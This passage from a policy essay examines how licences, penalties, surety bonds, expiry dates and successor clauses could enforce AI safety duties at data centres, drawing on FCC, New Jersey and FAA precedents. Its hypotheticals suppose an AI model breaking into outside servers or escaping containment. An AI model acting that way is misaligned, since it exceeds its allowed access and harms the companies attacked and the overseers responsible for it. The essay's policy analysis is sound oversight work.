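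The public found out in August, when the non-profit newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera near the site. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reported that at least 45 of the generators were running. The state issued its fine less than a month after that story, and 55 days after its inspectors saw the generators.

Each generator is the size of a lorry trailer and gives off heat, so a journalist with a thermal camera could check compliance with this duty from outside the site. Thermal images cannot show whether the operator has protected model weights or reported a break-in.

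An authority could stage incidents to test whether a data centre's operator meets its reporting duty. An inspector would rent an ordinary account at the data centre and run a harmless program that appears to break into an outside server, which the authority secretly owns. Someone posing as the server's owner would then complain to the operator, so that it could not claim ignorance, and the authority would check whether a report arrived within 24 hours. An operator that hid half its incidents would have a 3% chance of passing five such tests. The licence would need to permit the tests, and the operator might learn to recognise them. The tests would show whether the operator reports incidents it knows about, but not whether it would notice a well-hidden attack.

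The breach in Vineland continued after it was detected. *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026) reports that the state gave DataOne 45 days to get permits or shut the generators down, and let it run them in the meantime. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, suspected that the company was "breathing a sigh of relief". DataOne disagreed with the state's finding but said it would apply for permits and was switching to fuel cells. Hayes puts the size of the project at $17 billion, and the fine was about 0.006% of that.

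The city of Vineland used a different penalty at the same site, issuing two stop-construction orders after alleging that work on a gas tank and fuel cells had begun without its approval, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. Such an order costs a builder money every day without the city having to collect a fine.

### How large a penalty must be

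A company that weighs only money will comply if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authority detects the breach and imposes the penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose a licence requires guards, network monitoring and outside audits that cost a data centre operator $6 million a year, and the authority has a 20% chance of discovering within the year that the operator has skipped them. To outweigh the $6 million saved, the penalty must exceed $6 million ÷ 0.2, or $30 million. A fine the size of New Jersey's would not deter this operator even if the authority were certain to catch it.

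| Assumed chance of detection | Penalty needed if the authority always collects | Penalty needed if it collects half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | $120 million |
| 20% | $30 million | $60 million |
| 40% | $15 million | $30 million |
| 80% | $7.5 million | $15 million |

Better inspection can therefore make up for a low legal limit on fines, and so can a penalty other than a fine. If the authority barred the operator from installing new chips for 60 days, and the delay cost the operator $25 million, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough at a 20% chance of detection.

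The formula works less well for breaches that nobody chose, such as a guard forgetting to lock a door. It also compares the penalty only with the operator's gain and leaves out the harm to others, which could be far greater if someone stole a model's weights. For a duty like this, the authority should spend more on checks that prevent breaches than on penalties.

Large penalties can also lead operators to hide incidents. Suppose an honest report costs the operator $4 million in lost customers, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. Hiding the incident is then cheaper on average unless discovery would cost the operator more than $40 million in total. If the authority also fined operators $2 million for each reported incident, that threshold would rise to $60 million. An authority that wants reports should therefore keep first notices confidential for a time, avoid fining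 operators for incidents they report promptly, and reserve its heaviest penalty for concealment.

### Surety bonds

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, usually an insurer, to pay the government if the operator fails to meet a duty. The government can therefore be paid even if the operator is bankrupt. The operator pays the insurer a yearly fee, and the insurer can claim back from the operator whatever it pays the government.

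The FCC has required bonds from satellite operators mainly to discourage companies from obtaining licences they do not intend to use. For fleets in low orbit, the amount was once a flat $5 million, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Posting of bonds* (2014). The FCC later replaced this with an amount that rose over time. eCFR's *Surety bonds* (2026), from the online edition of federal regulations, gives the formula:

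*A* = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × *D*/2192

Here *A* is the amount of the bond, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and *D* is the number of days between the grant of the licence and its surrender, capped at 2,192 days (six years).

- After one year, *D* is 365 and the bond is $1,000,000 + $666,058, which rounds to $1.67 million.
- After three years, *D* is 1,096 and the bond is $1,000,000 + $2,000,000, or $3 million.

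The bond rose to its maximum of $5 million after six years, the deadline for the operator to have half its fleet in orbit. A company that gave up its plans could save money by returning its licence early. In July 2026, however, the FCC concluded that the rising bond did not encourage early returns particularly well, and that its low starting amount made speculative applications easier.

The new bond starts high and falls as the operator launches satellites:

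*B* = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × *N*/(0.9 × *M*)

*N* is the number of satellites deployed and *M* is the number authorised. An operator with permission for 3,000 satellites starts with a bond of $10 million. The bond falls to $6.67 million after 900 satellites and to zero after 2,700. Only operators that join a processing round have to post the bond. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* explains that the FCC dropped the requirement for most other satellite licensees, including those in geostationary orbit.

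Both bonds are small compared with the cost of a fleet. Amazon announced in 2020 that it would invest more than $10 billion in its satellite network, now called Amazon Leo. The old maximum bond of $5 million is less than 0.05% of that sum, and the new maximum is less than 0.1%. In the 3,000-satellite example, each satellite launched reduces the bond by about $3,700, which is too little to affect a decision to build one. The FCC had proposed a bond that grew with fleet size, which Amazon Leo estimated at $135 million for 15,000 satellites. The FCC chose a flat starting amount instead, partly to avoid discouraging large fleets.

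An operator can also miss the six-year deadline for deploying half its fleet and keep the new bond if it has one working satellite, though it moves to a later processing round. It forfeits the money only if it surrenders the licence or misses the nine-year deadline for deploying the whole fleet, and it owes nothing if it has deployed 90% by then.

A falling bond makes sense for a duty to launch satellites, because the operator eventually finishes that duty. A duty to keep a data centre secure lasts as long as the site operates, and the possible harm grows as the owner adds chips. An AI safety bond should therefore grow with the site. At an assumed rate of $100,000 per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site would need a $10 million bond and a one-gigawatt site would need $100 million. If an insurer charged 2% of the bond each year, the larger site's owner would pay $2 million annually. The insurer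 would have its own reason to inspect the site. It would probably refuse to insure a vague duty such as "operate AI safely", but it could price the risk of a failed shutdown test.

### Fines that companies need not pay

In 2024, the FCC fined four mobile companies over the sale of customers' location data. T-Mobile's fine was about $80 million, AT&T's $57 million, Verizon's $47 million and Sprint's $12 million. The same year, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases.

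The mobile companies paid their fines and appealed, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury too. The appeals courts split, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's fine because the FCC had decided the facts and the punishment before any jury could hear the case. The Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other fines because a company that refused to pay could have a jury trial later.

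In June 2026, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) settled the dispute in the FCC's favour by eight votes to one, but for a reason that weakens its fines. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FCC's procedure is constitutional because its orders create no duty to pay. An unpaid fine earns no interest, and the FCC may not hold the order against the company in other proceedings, although it may consider the underlying facts if the company can contest them. To collect, the FCC must refer the case to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue but does not have to. If it sues, it must prove the case to a jury from the beginning. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have refunded the companies, which had paid believing they had to.

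The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, though the cost of a trial and the damage to their reputation will still lead some to pay. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) calls the Justice Department's choice of whether to sue "the practical gateway to enforcement". The department had issued no formal policy on these cases when FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties* was published. The FCC's dependence on the department lowers *p* in the deterrence formula, even when the FCC knows about a breach. A company in the position of Dish, which settled its debris case for $150,000, now has less reason to settle.

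The FCC normally has only one year after a violation to begin the process of imposing a fine, so an operator that hid an AI incident for 13 months might escape one. The drafter can reduce this risk by making the duty to report continue until the operator has reported, so that each day without a report is a new breach.

At least eleven other federal statutes, including one that covers FERC's hydropower fines, use similar procedures, according to a brief that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so the ruling does not directly affect fines like New Jersey's, although a state's own constitution may guarantee a jury. An authority can also avoid much of the problem by choosing a penalty other than a fine. If a satellite licence forbids new launches until the operator files a missing report, the FCC has no fine to collect.

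### Licences in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy law can block the cancellation of a licence, which looks like the strongest penalty available. NextWave, a mobile company, won licences at auction in 1996 for about $4.7 billion and agreed to pay the FCC in instalments. It fell behind and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. Under its agreements with the government, a missed payment would automatically cancel the licences, so the FCC treated them as cancelled and auctioned the frequencies again.

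The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in January 2003 that NextWave could keep its licences. Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids the government from revoking a licence solely because a bankrupt company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. UPI (2003) reported that the decision cost the government the billions of dollars it could have received from the new auction.

The FCC argued that it had cancelled the licences for regulatory reasons and not simply to collect a debt. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, considered the motive irrelevant. ABI's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave* explains that the test was whether the missed payment alone had triggered the cancellation. Stevens (2003), in *Concurrence FCC v. Nextwave Personal Comms Inc*, added that a regulator may still cancel a bankrupt company's licence if the company cannot meet its other conditions.

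Whether an AI safety condition can be enforced against a bankrupt operator depends on its wording. "The licence ends if the Licensee does not pass a shutdown test within 90 days" would probably be enforceable, but the same clause triggered by failure to pay a safety fine probably would not, because the trigger is a debt. A duty to keep a surety bond in force is less certain to be enforceable, since the operator could argue that it is really a duty to pay the insurer.

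Cancellation may come too late to be useful even when the company is solvent, as it did with China Telecom Americas. A condition should therefore also let the authority impose milder penalties.

### Automatic and discretionary losses

Under the FCC's satellite rules, an operator can lose its licence or permission without any decision by an official. If it fails to post a required bond within 30 days, its licence becomes void. If it is outside a processing round and has no working satellite after seven years, its permission ends "without further notice". Officials do not have to find time to open a case, and the company cannot lobby them not to. These rules work because the facts are simple, whereas deciding whether an AI operator took "reasonable care" to contain a model needs a hearing.

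An automatic loss should also be mild enough that officials will let it happen. If one late report ended the licence of a data centre that served hospitals, the authority would almost certainly grant a waiver, and other operators would expect the same. The FCC limits such requests by requiring a satellite operator that wants a later deadline to file a verified statement. The statement must either show that unforeseeable events outside the operator's control caused the delay or identify "unique and overriding" public interest reasons for an extension.

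For a data centre, the losses could rise in steps. All the figures in this clause are assumptions.

> (a) If a quarterly report is more than five days late, the Licensee shall install no more AI chips until the Authority receives it. (b) If the Facility fails a shutdown test, the Licensee forfeits $2 million of its surety bond and shall restore the full bond within 30 days. (c) If the Facility fails a second test within 90 days, the Licensee shall reduce AI computing at the Facility by a quarter until it passes. (d) The Authority may revoke the licence, after a hearing, if the Licensee knowingly conceals a reportable incident or fails three tests in a year. (e) The Authority may suspend a penalty under (a) to (c) for up to 30 days if it publishes its reasons.

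Paragraph (a) penalizes a growing company heavily but barely affects one with no plans to expand, so the authority also needs the penalties in the later paragraphs. Paragraph (d) depends on what the operator did rather than what it owes, which should help the paragraph survive a bankruptcy. Paragraph (b) needs more care in a private contract, such as an interconnection agreement, because courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum far larger than any loss the breach could reasonably have caused. The parties should therefore record how they calculated the sum.

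### Who else may go to court

An authority may fail to enforce a duty because it lacks staff, fears a lawsuit or has new leaders who dislike the duty. The Communications Act partly solves this problem for FCC licences. If a company disobeys an FCC order, other than one for the payment of money, the FCC or any party injured by the disobedience can ask a federal court to enforce the order. If an AI model had attacked another company's servers, that company might be able to show such an injury.

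The federal Clean Air Act lets any person sue a company for building a major source of pollution without the required permit, so residents near a site like Vineland may not have to rely on the state. No federal statute gives the public a similar right over AI incidents, and a granting authority cannot create that right by writing it into a licence.

The parties to a contract can give a named outsider the right to enforce it. They must do so explicitly, since American courts generally presume that a government contract does not let members of the public sue. A data centre's lease or interconnection agreement could name the state attorney general and any customer that stores model weights at the site. The clause could require 30 days' notice and allow the court to order compliance but not damages, to discourage competitors from using it to harass the operator. This right would be most useful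 in an interconnection agreement, because an electricity company loses nothing when its customer fails to report an AI incident, so it has little reason to sue.

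## Expiry dates and the hand-over to a later regulator

An operator that faces inspections and penalties over an AI duty will want to know how long the duty lasts. The drafter worries that nobody will receive the reports if the duty ends before an AI regulator exists, and that the operator may have to satisfy two authorities with different rules if the duty continues after one is set up.

### Four ways for a duty to end

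A duty can end on a fixed date or when a stated event occurs, such as a new law taking effect. If its end depends on a review, the drafter has to choose whether the duty continues unless the authority ends it (renewal by default) or lapses unless the authority renews it (expiry by default).

| How the duty ends | If nobody acts | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | It ends on that date | The operator, which can wait for the date |
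| On an event, such as a new law | It continues until the event | The public while legislators are deadlocked; the operator if a weak law counts as the event |
| By review, with renewal as the default | It continues | The public, because the operator must argue for an end |
| By review, with expiry as the default | It lapses | The operator, because the authority must argue for renewal |

A duty with no end date is not safe either, since the FCC eventually waived Verizon's duty to sell unlocked phones. But a duty with a short fixed term may end before a regulator exists to take it over. If a new AI regulator has a 15% chance of starting work in any given year, the chance that the duty ends first is 72% for a two-year term, 32% for a seven-year term and 9% for a 15-year term. The 15% is only an assumption, but American telecom companies have accepted two-year and seven-year terms when they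 merged. Those mergers are the best-documented test of fixed dates.

### Merger promises with an end date

In 2006 AT&T wanted to buy BellSouth, the main telephone company in the south-eastern United States. The deal needed the FCC's consent, and the four commissioners who could vote were evenly divided. AT&T offered some promises in October and a longer list on 28 December. Quinn (2006), the company's senior vice-president, wrote in *Notice of Ex Parte Communication* that it did so "to break the impasse". The FCC approved the merger the next day.

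AT&T's promises ended automatically after 42 months unless the letter set another term. A duty to report on the quality of its high-capacity business lines lasted about four years, or until an FCC order with similar requirements took effect. Because the order would end this duty when it took effect, not when the FCC adopted it, there would be no gap between the two sets of requirements.

AT&T also promised not to sell any service that gave some internet traffic priority over other traffic because of its source or owner. The law firm Duane Morris explained that this net neutrality promise would end after two years, or earlier if Congress passed similar legislation. Congress passed no such law, so the promise expired in December 2008, almost three years before the FCC's general open-internet rules took effect. There is no well-documented case of AT&T selling priority on its home internet lines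 during that gap, but the company might have behaved the same way without the promise.

Companies can also technically keep a promise while weakening its effect. AT&T had promised to offer broadband for $10 a month, but it barely advertised the plan when it launched in June 2007. When the FCC approved Comcast's purchase of the media company NBCUniversal in January 2011, Comcast agreed to sell home internet without a television package for $49.95 a month for three years. The FCC later investigated whether Comcast was marketing this plan properly, and in 2012 the company paid $800,000 to settle and agreed to offer the plan for an extra year. An extension is a useful penalty for a duty with a fixed end date, because the operator cannot gain by complying badly until the duty expires.

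Comcast's net neutrality condition lasted seven years. It required the company to follow the FCC's 2010 open-internet rules even if a court struck them down, which a court largely did in January 2014. Until new rules took effect more than a year later, Comcast had to follow rules that its competitors could ignore. The condition expired in January 2018, a month after the FCC voted to repeal the general rules. In 2017 Comcast removed from its website a statement that it did not create paid fast lanes, although there is no public evidence that it has sold any since.

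Charter bought Time Warner Cable and Bright House Networks in May 2016. The FCC barred it from imposing data caps or charging customers by usage, and required it to connect its network to qualifying companies for free. The Federalist Society's *net neutrality should not live on through asymmetrical merger commitments* explains that both conditions lasted seven years, but Charter could ask the FCC to end them after five. Charter also had five years to extend its network to two million more locations and enrol 525,000 low-income households in a discounted plan.

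New York State took the toughest enforcement action. Its utility commission had approved the merger on condition that Charter extend its network there. In July 2018 the commission revoked its approval because Charter had missed its targets, and ordered the company to leave the state. Charter stayed and settled the following year, accepting a new timetable and paying $12 million towards further expansion.

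Three Charter customers, helped by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, challenged four of the FCC's conditions in court. Their bills had risen shortly after the merger, according to Justia's *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Federal Communications Commission* (2020). In August 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let them challenge the free connections and the discounted plan, but not the ban on data caps or the duty to build. The FCC had new leaders by then and did not defend the conditions on their merits, so the court cancelled the two it could consider, as Next TV's *Court Throws Out Two Charter/TWC Conditions* reports. Cooley's *D.C. Circuit Casts Doubt on FCC’s Authority to Impose Merger Conditions* (2020) says the court left open whether the FCC may impose such conditions at all.

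A condition can therefore end early because an agency chooses not to defend it. The drafter of an AI duty should put the supporting evidence in the public record, so that a safety group or another government body could ask to defend the duty if the authority will not.

Charter had separately asked the FCC to end the ban on data caps two years early, in May 2021. The FCC had not decided by January 2021, when Ajit Pai, its chairman and a critic of merger conditions, was about to leave. Charter then withdrew the request, according to Next TV's *Charter Withdraws Request to Exit Two Time Warner Merger Conditions*. The delay worked against Charter because the ban continued unless the FCC agreed to end it. Law Street Media's *Charter Communications Withdraws Petition to Sunset Merger Conditions* gives 18 May 2023 as the ban's final day.

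Charter still sells home internet without data caps, but this may be because of competition from mobile companies rather than a lasting effect of the condition. In February 2026 the FCC approved Charter's purchase of another cable company, Cox, without renewing the old conditions. Public Knowledge complained in *FCC Formally Approves Cox/Charter Merger in $34.5 Billion Deal Reducing Broadband Competition* that the FCC had not required "anything it wasn't already planning to do".

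### Whether these promises are voluntary

Randolph May, president of the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, criticised this practice as "regulation by condition" in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Neither the Communications Act nor the FCC's rules required the promises that May discussed. May argued that if the FCC thought some of them were good policy, it could have considered them as rules for the whole industry.

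The Heritage Foundation's *AT&T-BellSouth Merger* made a similar complaint in 2006. The Justice Department and 18 state commissions had already cleared the deal, and Congress had declined to regulate net neutrality. In its letter, AT&T also objected that its opponents wanted concessions they had failed to get from Congress. A company may call its promise voluntary when it made the promise to end an expensive delay. It also has little reason to sue after its merger goes through, which is why Charter's customers had to bring the case.

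Defenders of the promises reply that the FCC must decide whether a merger serves the public, and that a company can abandon the deal. In an FCC statement, Commissioner Michael Copps called the AT&T result "a modest victory for American consumers". Free Press argued in *Net Neutrality Saved in AT&T Merger* that the agreement "sets the bar for the entire industry", and promised to press Congress for a law. AT&T's promise was enforceable for two years, but Congress did not pass a general law.

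The critics are most persuasive when a condition is unrelated to the merger. But if two data centre companies merged and moved their customers' models into fewer buildings, the authority could reasonably ask for better security there.

### Temporary conditions on imaging satellites

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses private American satellites that take images of the Earth. In 2020 it created three classes of licence, with Tier 3 for systems whose capabilities no competitor could match. NOAA could add temporary national security conditions to Tier 3 licences, and the first set lasted up to three years, according to SpaceNews.

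Those conditions expired on 19 July 2023, when NOAA removed 39 of them from its Tier 3 licences. A Commerce Department official told Breaking Defense (2023) that this showed "a healthy process", because the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping the conditions. Because the conditions expired by default, officials who wanted to keep them had to justify them again. NOAA had written the conditions separately for each company and did not publish a detailed list of what it lifted, so outsiders cannot judge whether any were still useful.

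Expiry suited these conditions because the reason for them was temporary. A very sharp image poses less additional security risk once foreign companies sell similar ones. A location check on AI chips could reasonably expire too, when the chips become obsolete. A duty to report that a model has broken into an outside computer remains just as useful when competitors build similar models, so renewal is the better default.

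### The spaceflight learning period

An expiry date can also apply to a ban on regulation. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from proposing most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. The ban, known in the field as the "learning period", was meant to give a new industry eight years to gain experience.

The ban was due to end in 2012, after eight years. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, then in shorter steps to January 2025, and most recently to 1 January 2028. By then it will have lasted 23 years. The Congressional Research Service and its fuller report show that two of the later extensions were part of much larger laws, one on government funding and one on defence.

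That report, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), describes the dispute over ending the ban. In 2023 the FAA considered itself and the industry ready for the ban to end, and expected a final rule to take about five years from that April. The industry's advisory committee wanted to wait until flights were routine, which it thought "could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage".

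RAND recommended letting the ban expire. It did not find that the ban had helped the industry develop voluntary safety standards, which was one of the hopes for it. RAND also criticised the FAA's readiness tests for being too vague to measure progress and for setting no targets. Without a target, a company can always argue that the industry needs a few more years.

The safety record partly supports the companies. By May 2025, 51 private missions had carried people, and no passenger or member of the public had died. One crew member died in a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014. Under the law, the FAA may write rules in response to such an accident but does not have to. It wrote none, and the accident investigators had not recommended any.

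Congress could extend a temporary ban on AI rules in the same way. The June 2026 draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years, but that period might have grown much longer, because the companies that benefited would have had a strong reason to seek an extension. The comparison with private spaceflight is imperfect, since the draft also contained federal safety duties. Another difference is that spacecraft passengers must receive a written warning about the risks, whereas a company attacked by an escaped AI model has not agreed to take any risk.

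Legislators who want a ban to end on time should set measurable targets for readiness and let the regulator prepare its rules before the ban expires. The FAA cannot propose most passenger safety rules until 2028, so the final rules will come later than that. Legislators could also require the regulator to act after a serious accident or explain publicly why it did not.

Anyone drafting an infrastructure duty during a ban on AI rules should check what the ban covers. The learning period did not stop the FAA from setting medical and training requirements for spacecraft crews, because a crew's mistake could harm people on the ground. A grid authority might similarly keep a duty to test a data centre's shutdown controls if the duty protected the electricity supply.

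### Conformity clauses and grandfathering

A conformity clause, such as the one President Grant attached to the French telegraph cable, subjects an operator to rules adopted later. Grandfathering does the opposite by letting existing operators keep their old terms when the rules change. Grant's clause had no general rules to apply, but a similar clause in SpaceX's Starlink licence had rules to apply within months.

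SpaceX wanted its low-orbit satellites to exceed limits on the radio power they could send towards the ground. The limits protected dishes that receive signals from geostationary satellites. The FCC was already reconsidering them at SpaceX's request. In January 2026 the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) gave SpaceX a "time-limited waiver" for its operations in the United States while that work continued. SpaceX would have to comply with "any new rules upon the effective date of those rules". If it did not respond within 30 days to decline the grant, it formally accepted these terms.

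The waiver also protected other operators in the meantime. SpaceX had to keep its beams at least four degrees away from the path of geostationary satellites. If the FCC found that SpaceX had caused harmful interference, the company had to return to the old limits immediately. A conformity clause for AI needs interim terms like these, because the later rules may take years.

The FCC adopted the new rules on 30 April. Some satellite companies had asked it to delay them for up to 18 years or to grandfather existing systems. In *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), the FCC refused and applied the rules to current licence holders as well as new applicants, though operators could keep their old power limits if they preferred. DLA Piper's *FCC modernizes satellite spectrum-sharing rules* (2026) explains that operators can ask by letter to have old licence conditions updated.

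The order also sets out how far American law lets a new rule affect an existing licence. An agency generally cannot attach new penalties to past conduct, but it can change what a licence holder must do in future if the change is reasonable. An AI regulator could therefore require a data centre that opened in 2026 to report incidents from 2030, but could not fine the owner for failing to report an incident in 2027 unless a duty to report already existed. The conformity clause makes the future change easier to defend, because the owner cannot claim that it expected the old terms to last.

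The clause is even more useful in a contract or lease, where changing the terms can be expensive. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the federal government had broken its contracts with several savings banks when a new law removed accounting treatment the government had promised them. A government that leases land for a data centre should therefore state in the lease that later AI safety laws will apply to the tenant and that complying with them gives the tenant no claim for damages.

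The new rules for Starlink were more generous than the old limits and required a gap of only three degrees where the waiver had required four, so the case does not show that a conformity clause can make a company accept a stricter rule. SatNews (2026) accepted that the old limits were obsolete but criticised the FCC for granting the waiver before it had finished the rules. The FCC then mentioned the waiver when it explained why the new rules should apply immediately, which shows that an early permission can influence the rule that will later govern it.

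That influence could also help AI safety. If ten data centres had filed incident reports for three years, a new regulator would know what the reports cost and which questions produced useful answers. It might adopt the same form for everyone, which would carry the licence condition into later law.

Investors may dislike an open-ended clause, for the same reason that bidders avoided the D Block. The drafter can limit the clause to AI safety rules that apply to all similar facilities and allow a reasonable time to comply. The drafter should also decide whether a later, weaker rule reduces the operator's duties or whether only a stricter rule changes them.

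### A successor clause

A conformity clause specifies which rules will apply later, while a successor clause specifies who will receive the reports and use the authority's powers. A clause in a data centre's licence might read as follows, with illustrative dates and periods:

> (a) The Successor is the first public body that a statute requires to receive reports of serious AI incidents from facilities of this kind. (b) Within 30 days of the Successor starting work, the Authority shall send it all reports, logs and test results it holds under this licence. The Licensee consents to this transfer. From then on, the Licensee shall send its reports to the Successor and admit the Successor's inspectors. (c) The Authority keeps its power to penalise a breach of this licence until a statute gives the Successor power to penalise the same breach. Until then, the Authority may rely on the Successor's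 written findings. (d) A duty in this licence ends when a statutory rule takes effect that requires at least as much of the Licensee. The duty resumes if a court or legislature suspends that rule. (e) If no Successor has started work by 1 January 2032, the duties continue. The Authority shall review them that year and every three years afterwards. It may end a duty only by publishing a decision that explains why the duty is no longer needed. (f) If the Authority ceases to exist and no other body takes over this licence, the Licensee shall send its reports to the State Attorney General.

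Paragraph (a) describes the successor by its function because a named body can change or disappear, as the institute named in Executive Order 14141 soon did. A purely advisory AI institute would not qualify, because the clause requires a body that a statute obliges to receive the reports.

The consent in paragraph (b) matters because incident reports may contain trade secrets that the granting authority could not otherwise share. The authority should also check that the successor can protect those secrets from public release. Old reports would let the successor see whether a newly reported fault had occurred before.

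Paragraph (c) deals with a regulator that has expertise but no power to penalise anyone. The granting authority can use the regulator's findings as evidence, but it must still make its own decision and give the operator a hearing where the law requires one.

Under paragraph (d), a weak new law does not end a stronger duty. If a statute required incident reports within 15 days, for example, the licensee would still have to send the first notice within 24 hours. The paragraph's second sentence works like Comcast's condition, which continued to apply after a court struck down the general rules. The parties may disagree about whether a new rule requires "at least as much", so the authority could publish a comparison before the rule takes effect. It could also accept one report for both the existing duty and the new rule.

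Paragraph (e) makes renewal the default. An operator might reasonably object to a temporary duty that could last as long as its licence. The drafter could address this objection by having expensive duties, such as outside security audits, expire by default, and cheap ones, such as incident reports, renew by default.

None of these paragraphs would preserve a duty imposed by a state if Congress overrode it. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, could end a state's reporting condition on AI developers even if the federal regulator needed another two years to start work. Congress could prevent that gap by keeping existing state conditions in force until the federal regulator starts accepting reports.
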